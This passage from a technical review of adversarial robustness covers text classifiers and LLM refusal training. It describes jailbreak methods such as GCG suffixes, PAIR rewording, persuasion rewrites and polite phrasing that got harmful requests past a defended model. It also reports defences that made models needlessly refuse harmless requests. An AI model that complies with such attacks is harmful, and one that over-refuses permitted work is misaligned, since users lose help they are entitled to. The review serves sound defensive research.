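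Ordinary ASCC, PGD and FreeLB were not overconfident, and calibration barely changed their results. Extreme confidence therefore probably does not explain ASCC's gains in earlier experiments, although Raina and colleagues tested only transformers, while Dong and colleagues' main results were for an LSTM and a convolutional network. Adding gradient normalisation to ASCC raised its accuracy under TextFooler to 54.3%, and calibration brought it back down to 15.1%. However, the calibrated figures match those for ordinary ASCC to the second decimal place under all four attacks. Two separately trained models would be very unlikely to match so closely, so the PGD results are safer evidence.

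An extremely underconfident model can also mislead an attacker, because all its probabilities are close to one half. The effect on word-substitution attacks was small, with accuracy under PWWS rising from 20.4% to 25.2%. Ordinary calibration did not remove this effect, so Raina and colleagues searched directly for the temperature at which an attack was most effective, and accuracy under PWWS fell to 20.9%.

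Testing a model on adversarial examples made against another model is not an adequate substitute for calibration. DDi-AT had 52.5% accuracy on texts that TextFooler had made against the ordinary model, far above the 18.4% measured with calibration.

### A gain that survives calibration

Raina and colleagues also used temperature as a defence by dividing the logits by 200 during training. The model then needs much larger gaps between its logits to reach a low loss. Before calibration, it scored 56.6% under TextFooler and 61.0% under PWWS. After calibration, it scored 26.8% and 31.5%, compared with 18.8% and 21.4% for the same training at a temperature of 1. About three-quarters of the apparent gain disappeared, but 8 to 10 points remained, and clean accuracy fell by only one point.

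Widening the gap between logits makes a model more robust only if the gap grows relative to the effect of word swaps, which may also increase. Raina and colleagues left it to future work to explain rigorously why training achieves this. The gain also depends on the data. On AG News, raising the training temperature to 20 lowered calibrated accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%. When they trained on only 10,000 of the articles, the same change raised accuracy from 32.3% to 38.3%.

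### Votes hide errors too

Defences that classify many random variants of a text can hide the signal that attacks use in another way. Li and colleagues ran SAFER on 100 variants of each AG News article and combined the predictions by averaging the logits or counting votes. Clean accuracy was 94.3% with both methods, but accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 31.8% with averaged logits and 78.6% with votes.

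If all 100 variants vote for the correct label, a word swap can weaken every prediction without changing any votes. The attacker sees no progress and gives up on the word. Li and colleagues attributed the higher score to this and recommended averaging the logits when testing a defence. This problem doesn't affect SAFER's certificates, because they don't rely on an attack failing.

Like random substitution encoding, the random variants also add noise to the attacker's measurements, and none of the attacks in Li and colleagues' comparison corrects for this noise.

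### Rules that flatter a defence

Some limits on the attacker reflect a realistic threat, while others mainly save computing time. Li and colleagues allowed 50 queries per word, or about 2,200 for an average AG News article and 10,400 for an average IMDB review. They left out the genetic and particle swarm attacks because both were slow and did badly within this limit, although particle swarm had found the most adversarial examples in Yoo and colleagues' comparison.

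Li and colleagues argued that allowing attackers unlimited queries would be unfair to defenders, because almost no model stays accurate against such attacks. This is a reason to expect low robust accuracy, but it doesn't justify measuring something else. A limit is appropriate if the real system also limits queries, in which case the result measures accuracy against an attacker with that limit.

A defence that only slows an attack's search will look effective if the test tightly limits the number of steps. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) gives an example with retrievers, models that score how well a document matches a query. Training against a rudimentary attack reduced that attack's success rate from 99.7% to 78.0% and raised the average number of steps from 63 to 263. Another attack, HotFlip, still succeeded every time, but needed 24 steps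 on average instead of 16. If the test had stopped HotFlip after 20 steps, training would probably have appeared to help against it.

The limit on changed words matters at least as much. Hou and colleagues attacked an ordinary BERT model on SST-2 with different limits. TextFooler succeeded on 14.6% of sentences when it could change up to 5% of the words, 42.7% at 10% and 82.8% at 25%. Two papers with different limits can therefore report very different accuracies for equally robust models. The right limit depends partly on whether the sentences keep their meaning, since each additional change could alter the correct label.

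Measured robustness also depends on how an attack filters its substitutes. Removing the language-model filter from the genetic attack hurt Zhou and colleagues' random-synonym model far more than it hurt DNE. If one study filters the genetic attack and another doesn't, comparing their defences mixes the effect of the filter with that of training.

### How ASCC and DNE fared in retests

The original experiments on ASCC, DNE and SAFER used the same synonym list for training and attack. This fairly tests whether a method protects against the substitutions it covers, but doesn't show what happens when the attacker uses other words.

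On AG News, as the section on embeddings described, using a different list cost these defences 11 to 16 points under TextFooler. Li and colleagues' results for BERT on IMDB, again with different lists, were worse:

| Defence | Unmodified | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Fixed adversarial examples | 91.9% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
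| ASCC | 87.8% | 19.4% | 14.1% | 11.0% |
| DNE | 90.4% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| SAFER | 91.5% | 39.5% | 40.0% | 38.5% |

ASCC outperformed training on fixed adversarial examples only under BERT-Attack, and it lost more clean accuracy. Dong and colleagues had reported 70.2% accuracy for BERT with ASCC on the same dataset under the genetic attack, with the attack and the defense using the same substitution list.

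The retest put these methods at a disadvantage because the defenders' synonym list was worse than the attacker's as well as different from it. The defenders' list came from ordinary embeddings, in which "good" and "bad" are neighbours, and a model that trains on a hull containing both words learns to ignore the difference between them. This matters much more for film reviews than for news topics, and Li and colleagues tested shared lists only on AG News, a news-topic dataset. Testing the defenders with a different list of good synonyms, from WordNet for example, would have separated the effect of a poor list from the effect of a mismatched one.

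The ASCC models may also have differed. BERT trained with ASCC had 87.8% clean accuracy in the retest but only 77.5% in Dong and colleagues' experiments, which suggests the original training put more weight on robustness.

Raina and colleagues also retested ASCC, with mixed results. It raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 49.8% on AG News, but lowered it from 17.8% to 15.1% on short film reviews and from 5.8% to 4.6% on a set of tweets labelled by emotion. According to their list of settings, though, ASCC's search took five steps with a learning rate of 0.03, whereas Dong and colleagues used ten steps with a rate of 10. With such small steps, the weights on the synonyms would probably barely change, so the model would train on nearly the same mixture the search started from.

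In Hou and colleagues' retest, ASCC was much more robust than ordinary BERT to one attack but not to two others. GBDA, which uses gradients to adjust the probability of each possible word, succeeded on 85.7% of SST-2 sentences against ordinary BERT and on only 27.7% against ASCC. TextGrad succeeded almost as often against ASCC (92.0%) as against ordinary BERT (93.5%). BBA, a query-based attack, succeeded more often against ASCC (91.7%) than against ordinary BERT (86.0%).

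GBDA's failure against ASCC seems to be specific to that attack, since TextGrad also uses gradients and HotFlip's success rate rose slightly against ASCC. Otherwise, gradient masking would be an obvious explanation, because a query-based attack succeeded where GBDA failed. Whatever the cause, GBDA missed sentences that fool ASCC.

Together, the retests support a narrower claim than the original results did. ASCC and DNE can protect substantially against a known list of synonyms, but much less against words outside it. The retests showed almost no benefit from ASCC on short film reviews.

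### Newer benchmarks with the same weakness

Wang and Lin published a broader benchmark in 2025, covering six datasets and attacking whole test sets instead of samples. They left out ASCC and DNE because those methods need a synonym list. Training at a high temperature gave the best results. They credited this method with counteracting the illusion of robustness, but the procedure they describe does not include calibrating the models before attacking them.

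Their results can be compared with those of Raina and colleagues, who also trained models at a temperature of 10 on the same film reviews and attacked them with TextFooler, but calibrated them first:

| Model | Wang and Lin, ordinary training | Wang and Lin, temperature 10 | Raina and colleagues, ordinary training | Raina and colleagues, temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.9% | 35.3% | 21.0% | 25.9% |
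| RoBERTa | 6.8% | 42.4% | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| DeBERTa | 9.9% | 47.8% | 18.8% | 23.2% |

Wang and Lin found gains of 31 to 38 points, while Raina and colleagues found gains of about 5. The ordinary models also scored differently in the two studies, so other settings must have varied too. Even so, most of the improvement in the newer benchmark is probably illusory and would disappear with calibration.

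Recent tests use old attacks. Wang and Lin used TextFooler and TextBugger, and *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) uses these two and PWWS. Both papers explain that TextAttack, the standard software library, offers little support for newer attacks. A defence published in 2025 may therefore have been tested only against attacks from 2018 and 2019, which its developers could study in advance.

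### What a sound evaluation contains

Evaluators should state the attack set and apply the same limits and filters to every attack and defence. Otherwise, a higher score could come from an easier test rather than a better model. They should also have people label a sample of the successful attacks, since a model is right to change its answer when the substitutions change the text's meaning.

Evaluators should calibrate a model before attacking it, as Raina and colleagues recommend for every evaluation. This takes little computation because it only fits one number, the temperature, using unaltered texts. For an underconfident model, evaluators may instead have to search for the temperature at which the attack does the most damage. Attacking the gap between logits is a useful cross-check because it doesn't depend on how the softmax rounds its output.

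Using several attacks gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. Each attack can only reveal errors, so a text should count as correct only if it withstands all of them, as in Ivgi and Berant's experiments. At least one attack should be adaptive, meaning that it is designed with knowledge of the defence to get around it. Against a randomised defence, it would average the results of repeated queries. Against a defence that takes a vote, it would search using the average logits and then test the result on the vote itself. The evaluators should keep raising the number of queries until accuracy stops falling. If accuracy is still falling at the query limit, the final figure depends more on that limit than on the model.

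The tests should use both the substitution list from training and a list of comparable quality that the developers have not used. The first tests whether the method solves the problem it was designed for, and the second tests how much protection is left when an attacker chooses other words. A defence that does well only on the first may still be useful if the system can restrict substitutions to that list, but a spam filter can't restrict which synonyms spammers use.

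Papers should report clean accuracy alongside every robustness result. A classifier that labels every IMDB review "positive" is right half the time, and no attack can lower its accuracy. Attack success rates can mislead because they usually exclude texts the model already gets wrong. An attack can therefore have a lower success rate against a less accurate model, even if that model classifies fewer texts correctly under attack.

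Evaluators should check every sentence in the attack set when it is small enough. Only this test measures what the searches miss, and even a few hundred short texts would show whether a new training method has made its own attack less reliable. For longer texts, a certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy to compare with the upper bound from the attacks, as with Jia and colleagues' IMDB network.

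## Does the approach carry over to large language models?

Most of the classifiers in the experiments so far were no larger than BERT, whose base version has about 110 million parameters. Large language models can have hundreds of billions. People use them both to classify text, by describing the labels in a prompt, and to write answers. The same word swaps can be used against a prompted classifier as against BERT, but when the model writes an answer there is no fixed list of labels, so adversarial training needs a different loss and a different attack set.

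### How much do word changes still matter?

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, attacked three prompted models with synonym swaps. Their attack looks for texts that fool a combination of four smaller networks, then tries the ten most promising ones on the target. These are the resulting accuracies, calculated from the reported success rates, with BERT for comparison:

| Model | AG News, unmodified | AG News, attacked | Yelp, unmodified | Yelp, attacked |
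|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 81.6% | 50.0% | 94.2% | 33.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 75.0% | 43.8% | 93.6% | 25.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.4% | 55.8% | 95.0% | 33.8% |
| BERT | 93.0% | 38.3% | 97.1% | 6.8% |

The large models withstood the word substitutions better than BERT did, but two of the four smaller networks are closely related to BERT, so texts that fool them are more likely to fool BERT too. The search also never queried the large models, and a search that did would probably find more errors.

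Newer models also lose accuracy when questions are reworded. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) had a language model replace words with synonyms in three sets of questions, then tested 23 models on them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, accuracy fell by 7.72 percentage points on average. GPT-5-mini fell from 80.0% to 70.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 84.9% to 76.1%. Rearranging the sentences without changing the words lowered accuracy by only 1.64 points.

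Some of the reworded questions may no longer be fair. One asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The rewording changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, to "Ladder of necessities". The score fell by only 3.38 points on SQuAD, where the model has to find an answer in a passage and the rewording did not change that answer.

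Kostić and colleagues also found that larger models lost more points on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. This is weak evidence that size makes models fragile, because a model that is guessing among four options already scores only about 25% and has little room to fall further. As a share of the score above that level, Gemma 3's loss was 20% with 1 billion parameters and 18% with 27 billion, while Qwen3's was 24% with 4 billion and 16% with 235 billion. Larger models lost fewer points on the other two sets of questions.

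Memorisation could explain part of the drop. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) found that two models with about 7 billion parameters did worse on paraphrased science questions, and suggested that they had partly memorised the originals. Memorisation would inflate the original scores, so the drop would overstate the models' sensitivity to wording. It should also cause larger drops on older benchmarks, whose questions have had longer to get into training data. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found such a tendency, but it was not statistically significant.

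Not every test finds a drop in performance. *PersistBench* (2026) measures how often models misuse what they remember about a user, such as by bringing it into an unrelated conversation. Paraphrasing 50 test cases changed Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate for this kind of leak from 36% to 34% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68% to 76%. GPT-5.2's rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, stayed at 52%.

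A model's average accuracy can stay the same across wordings even when many of its answers change. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) raises this problem about most studies of rewording. If a model is right on 80% of questions in each of two wordings but fails on entirely different questions, it is right in both wordings on only 60%. Nobody in these studies searched for the worst wording against a recent model, so current models' robust accuracy could be well below all of these figures.

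### A harmful response instead of a wrong label

Most adversarial training of generative models aims to make them refuse harmful requests, however an attacker words them. Each training example has a request $x$, a safe response $y$ (usually a refusal) and a harmful response $\hat y$ that the attacker wants. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, use a loss with three parts, which Mantas Mazeika and others had introduced earlier that year:

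$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\underbrace{-\ln p_\theta(y\,|\,x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}}+\underbrace{\ln p_\theta(\hat y\,|\,x+\delta)}_{\text{away}}\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\underbrace{-\ln p_\theta(y\,|\,x)}_{\text{utility}}\big].$$

The first part makes the safe response more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful one less likely. The third trains the model on ordinary conversations, because otherwise it could do well in training by refusing every request.

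The attacker chooses $\delta$ to make $\hat y$ as likely as possible. With only two labels, this would also make the correct label as unlikely as possible, but a generative model can give many other responses. Suppose one perturbation gives the refusal a probability of 0.90 and the harmful response 0.02, while another gives them 0.05 and 0.01. The attacker picks the first, although the model refuses far less often under the second and the first two parts of the loss have a higher sum there ($-1.61$ against $-3.81$). The inner search therefore doesn't maximise the loss that the outer step minimises, so Danskin's theorem doesn't justify the update even if the search is perfect. Xhonneux and colleagues mention a separate attack on the safe response as an option for future work.

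The attack set is also much larger. An attacker may reword the whole request or append a suffix of arbitrary tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ ten-token suffixes, compared with $10^{31}$ versions of a typical IMDB review under Jia and colleagues' synonym lists.

Training a large language model to refuse harmful requests doesn't require a synonym list, because a harmful request is usually still harmful when nonsense text is added to the end. The training label is therefore more likely to stay correct than in sentiment classification, where swapping a word can turn a positive review into a negative one. The difficulty is with harmless requests, which the model must keep answering even when they resemble the ones it has learned to refuse.

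### A hull with 50,000 corners

ASCC's relaxation also works for suffixes. At each position, the search can use a weighted average of every embedding in the vocabulary rather than a single token's embedding, and the attack in *Reward Under Attack* does this. The mathematics is the same as for ASCC's convex hull, but the list of words is much longer.

The hull loses its main advantage at this scale, though. The hull of a word and its eight substitutes is a small, thin region of the embedding space, while the hull of fifty thousand tokens can span every dimension of a 4,096-dimensional space and contains mixtures of unrelated words. Ten positions need 500,000 weights instead of 90, and the highest possible entropy per position rises from 2.20 to 10.8, so a search has to reduce the entropy much further to reach a real token.

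An attacker can accept this because only the final tokens matter. In training, a region this large would include many inputs that don't resemble any text, which Dong and colleagues wanted to avoid. Xhonneux and colleagues instead used a small ball around each token of the original request.

### Training in a ball around the request

The CAT method moves each token's embedding by at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, in ten gradient steps. It only perturbs existing tokens, whereas a suffix attack adds new ones, so the set of allowed perturbations does not contain the suffix attacks. Only experiments can show whether training on these perturbations helps against real attacks.

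CAT takes much less computation than R2D2, the method that Mazeika and others had proposed. R2D2 trains on real suffixes, and finding one takes 2,570 passes through the model, while CAT needs 20 passes per example. A single update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT, although R2D2's batches were four times as large.

A variant called CAPO does without ordinary conversations. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, whose probabilities are $p_0$, by computing

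$$h=\ln\frac{p_\theta(y\,|\,x+\delta)}{p_0(y\,|\,x)}-\ln\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\,|\,x+\delta)}{p_0(\hat y\,|\,x)},$$

and minimises $\big(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$. With $\beta=0.25$, the target is $h=2$, which means that the odds of the safe response against the harmful one should be about 7.4 times as high under attack as they were originally without one. Training has no reason to go beyond the target, so the model is less likely to end up refusing everything. Over a whole training run, CAPO used 299 times fewer passes than R2D2.

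Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 harmful requests. Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, withstood all three of their main attacks on every request after CAPO training. Fine-tuning another model in the same way but without perturbations brought no improvement, so the perturbations were essential.

They also reported a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the continuous attack and its loss under GCG, a suffix attack that uses gradients to shortlist token changes, much as HotFlip does. They concluded that the continuous loss can stand in for the discrete one. But their p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, all versions of the same one.

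Independent results were less favourable to CAT. *MixAT* (2025) retested CAT and R2D2 on Zephyr-7B against several attacks, including PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Xhonneux and colleagues had found that PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against CAT and 40% against R2D2. In the retest, it succeeded on 42.5% against the published CAT model and 7.5% against R2D2, reversing the ranking. Each test used only 40 requests, but a gap this wide probably also reflects differences in the attack setup or the prompts given to the models.

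R2D2 became more robust but much less useful. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it refused "Tell me a story" but would answer "Could you please tell me a story?" The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands. Rewording harmful requests in the polite form, as any user might, also got some of them past the model, even though it had been trained against attacks found by an elaborate search.

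Standard tests of ability did not reveal this problem. Multiple-choice tests usually leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a text as a conversation, and R2D2 refused much less often without it.

### Starting from a reworded request

MixAT combines real text with continuous perturbations. It first rewords a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then searches a ball around the result. If $R(x)$ is the set of rewordings, the region is

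$$\{x'+\delta : x'\in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\}.$$

Half of the training batches use reworded requests and half use the originals, both with perturbations. A simpler version, DualAT, trains on rewordings and perturbations separately. The results below are success rates on 40 harmful requests, so lower is better, except in the last column. That column gives the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered, from a set designed to provoke needless refusals:

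| Model and training | Rewording attack | GCG suffix | Any attack tried | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, no defence | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT, retrained | 25.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Rewordings only | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
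| MixAT with some suffixes | 0.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, no defence | 60.0% | 70.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 47.2% |

Zephyr remained vulnerable to suffix attacks after training on rewordings alone, and to rewording attacks after CAT. MixAT protected it well against both, and against attacks not used in training. The fourth column is the fairest measure of robustness, since a request counts as safe only if every attack fails.

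The robust version of Qwen2.5-32B refused more than half of the harmless requests (last column), which makes the result much less impressive. Some of the lower attack success therefore comes from refusing more requests of every kind. The model's multiple-choice score on MMLU hardly changed, but its score for following instructions in conversation fell from 85.4 to 70.3.

Fresh attacks mattered here as they had for IMDB classifiers. When all the adversarial examples came from the original model, at least one attack succeeded on 25% of requests against Zephyr-7B, up from 12.5% with fresh examples. For Llama-3-8B the share was 52.5%, up from 25%. (The 12.5% differs from the 15% in the table by a single request.)

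Training Zephyr-7B with MixAT cost about $11, compared with $192 for R2D2. The discrete search is still the expensive part, even when it is used for only a few examples. Adding real suffixes to a tenth of the training examples lengthened training from about two hours to 16.

Robustness also depends on how many times an attacker can try. Chat models usually generate text partly at random, and *MixAT* reports that more randomness barely changed the average attack success rate but raised the chance of at least one harmful response in ten tries. Testing only one response per request can miss this added risk.

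### Training only a few parameters

CAT and MixAT do not update the whole model. They use LoRA, which keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a small correction,

$$W=W_0+\lambda AB,$$

where $A$ and $B$ have far fewer entries than $W_0$. Normally $\lambda$ is 1. In *MixAT*'s experiments, lowering it after training made the model less robust but more useful, and values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness. A developer can thus adjust the balance without training again.

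Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, studied adversarial training with LoRA and similar methods when there are few training examples. Their basic method, SDBN, takes one step of $10^{-4}$ in every coordinate of the embeddings. They tested it on customers' banking questions, using DeBERTa and a small part of the training data, and measured the gain in percentage points over the same training without perturbations:

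| Parameters trained | Unmodified | Words replaced | Words deleted | Words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 23.6 | 18.8 | 18.7 | 17.1 |
| Bias terms only | 16.0 | 11.2 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| Small added layers | 13.3 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| All | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that with fewer parameters to adjust, the model makes better use of the adversarial examples and is less likely to overfit to them. But accuracy rose more on unmodified text than on altered text in every row of the results table, so the gap between the two widened. The method mainly made the models more accurate, which is valuable when data is scarce but is not the same as making them robust. The alterations were also random, with no search for the worst one.

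The step is also so small that the region training covers can hardly contain any change of word, although Cohen and colleagues argue that altered sentences fall inside it. In BERT, changing each of the 768 coordinates by $10^{-4}$ moves a word's embedding by about 0.003, while two word embeddings are on average 1.48 apart. When Cohen and colleagues tried a step of $10^{-2}$, accuracy fell to 4.4%.

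They found the continuous version less effective for generative tasks, so they replaced it with a discrete one. GPT-5.2 writes several variants of each training example in advance, with paraphrases and typing errors, and training uses whichever variant currently has the highest loss. This solves the inner maximisation exactly, but only over those few variants. With 200 training examples, the discrete version raised Llama-3.2-1B's share of exactly correct answers on SQuAD from 58.9% to 59.8%, and from 47.3% to 52.2% when random words were replaced by words that sound like them. Here the gain was larger on altered text, as one would expect if the model had become more robust, but training on misspelled variants may have prepared it for this particular test.

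### Does a larger model help?

Wider networks were more robust in Mądry and colleagues' image experiments, but the evidence for text is mixed. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters and attacked them with suffixes. On IMDB, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Howe and colleagues cite other work that found some benefit from size against word substitutions.

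Model size helped more when combined with adversarial training. Each round consisted of attacking the current model, adding 200 new examples to a pool, and training on a mixture of these and ordinary texts. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but they used more computation overall because each round required much more.

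Larger models were also more robust when the attacker moved the added tokens from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through. No model was reliably robust when the tokens came at the beginning. Even the largest models therefore learned a defence that depended on where the attack appeared.

Attackers can also use more compute. Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against a model whose defender has used an amount $D$ on adversarial training. The attacker's compute grew roughly like $D^s$, with $s$ below 1 for every model size. If $s$ were 0.5, doubling the defender's compute would increase what the attacker needs by only 41%, so an attacker who previously had just enough and also doubled their compute would have more than enough.

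Larger models started from a better position, since attacking them took more compute when the same amount of compute was used for defence. Howe and colleagues think that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues, but that extrapolates well beyond the models they tested. They also used GCG to train the defenders, and a method that needs less compute, such as CAT, might change the balance.

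### Are there certificates at this scale?

None of the certificates described so far covers the written answers of a large language model. The methods of Bouri and Saoud and of Bouri and colleagues, which are among the most recent, still apply only to classifiers. These certificates prove that a classifier's label stays the same, but a written response has no such label. Two refusals can have no words in common, so a proof would first need an exact definition of which responses are harmful.

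Model size is a further obstacle. Interval bounds were already useless for BERT, and Cohen and colleagues judge that certified methods do not scale naturally to large generative models.

A large model that only chooses a label could still use a vote like SAFER's, because the vote needs only the predicted labels. With Ye and colleagues' settings, that would take 5,000 runs of the model per text, and the proof would hold only for the listed synonyms. If the attacker could put any token at any position, SAFER would have to draw its random replacements from the whole vocabulary, and the variants it votes on would be random tokens unrelated to the original text.
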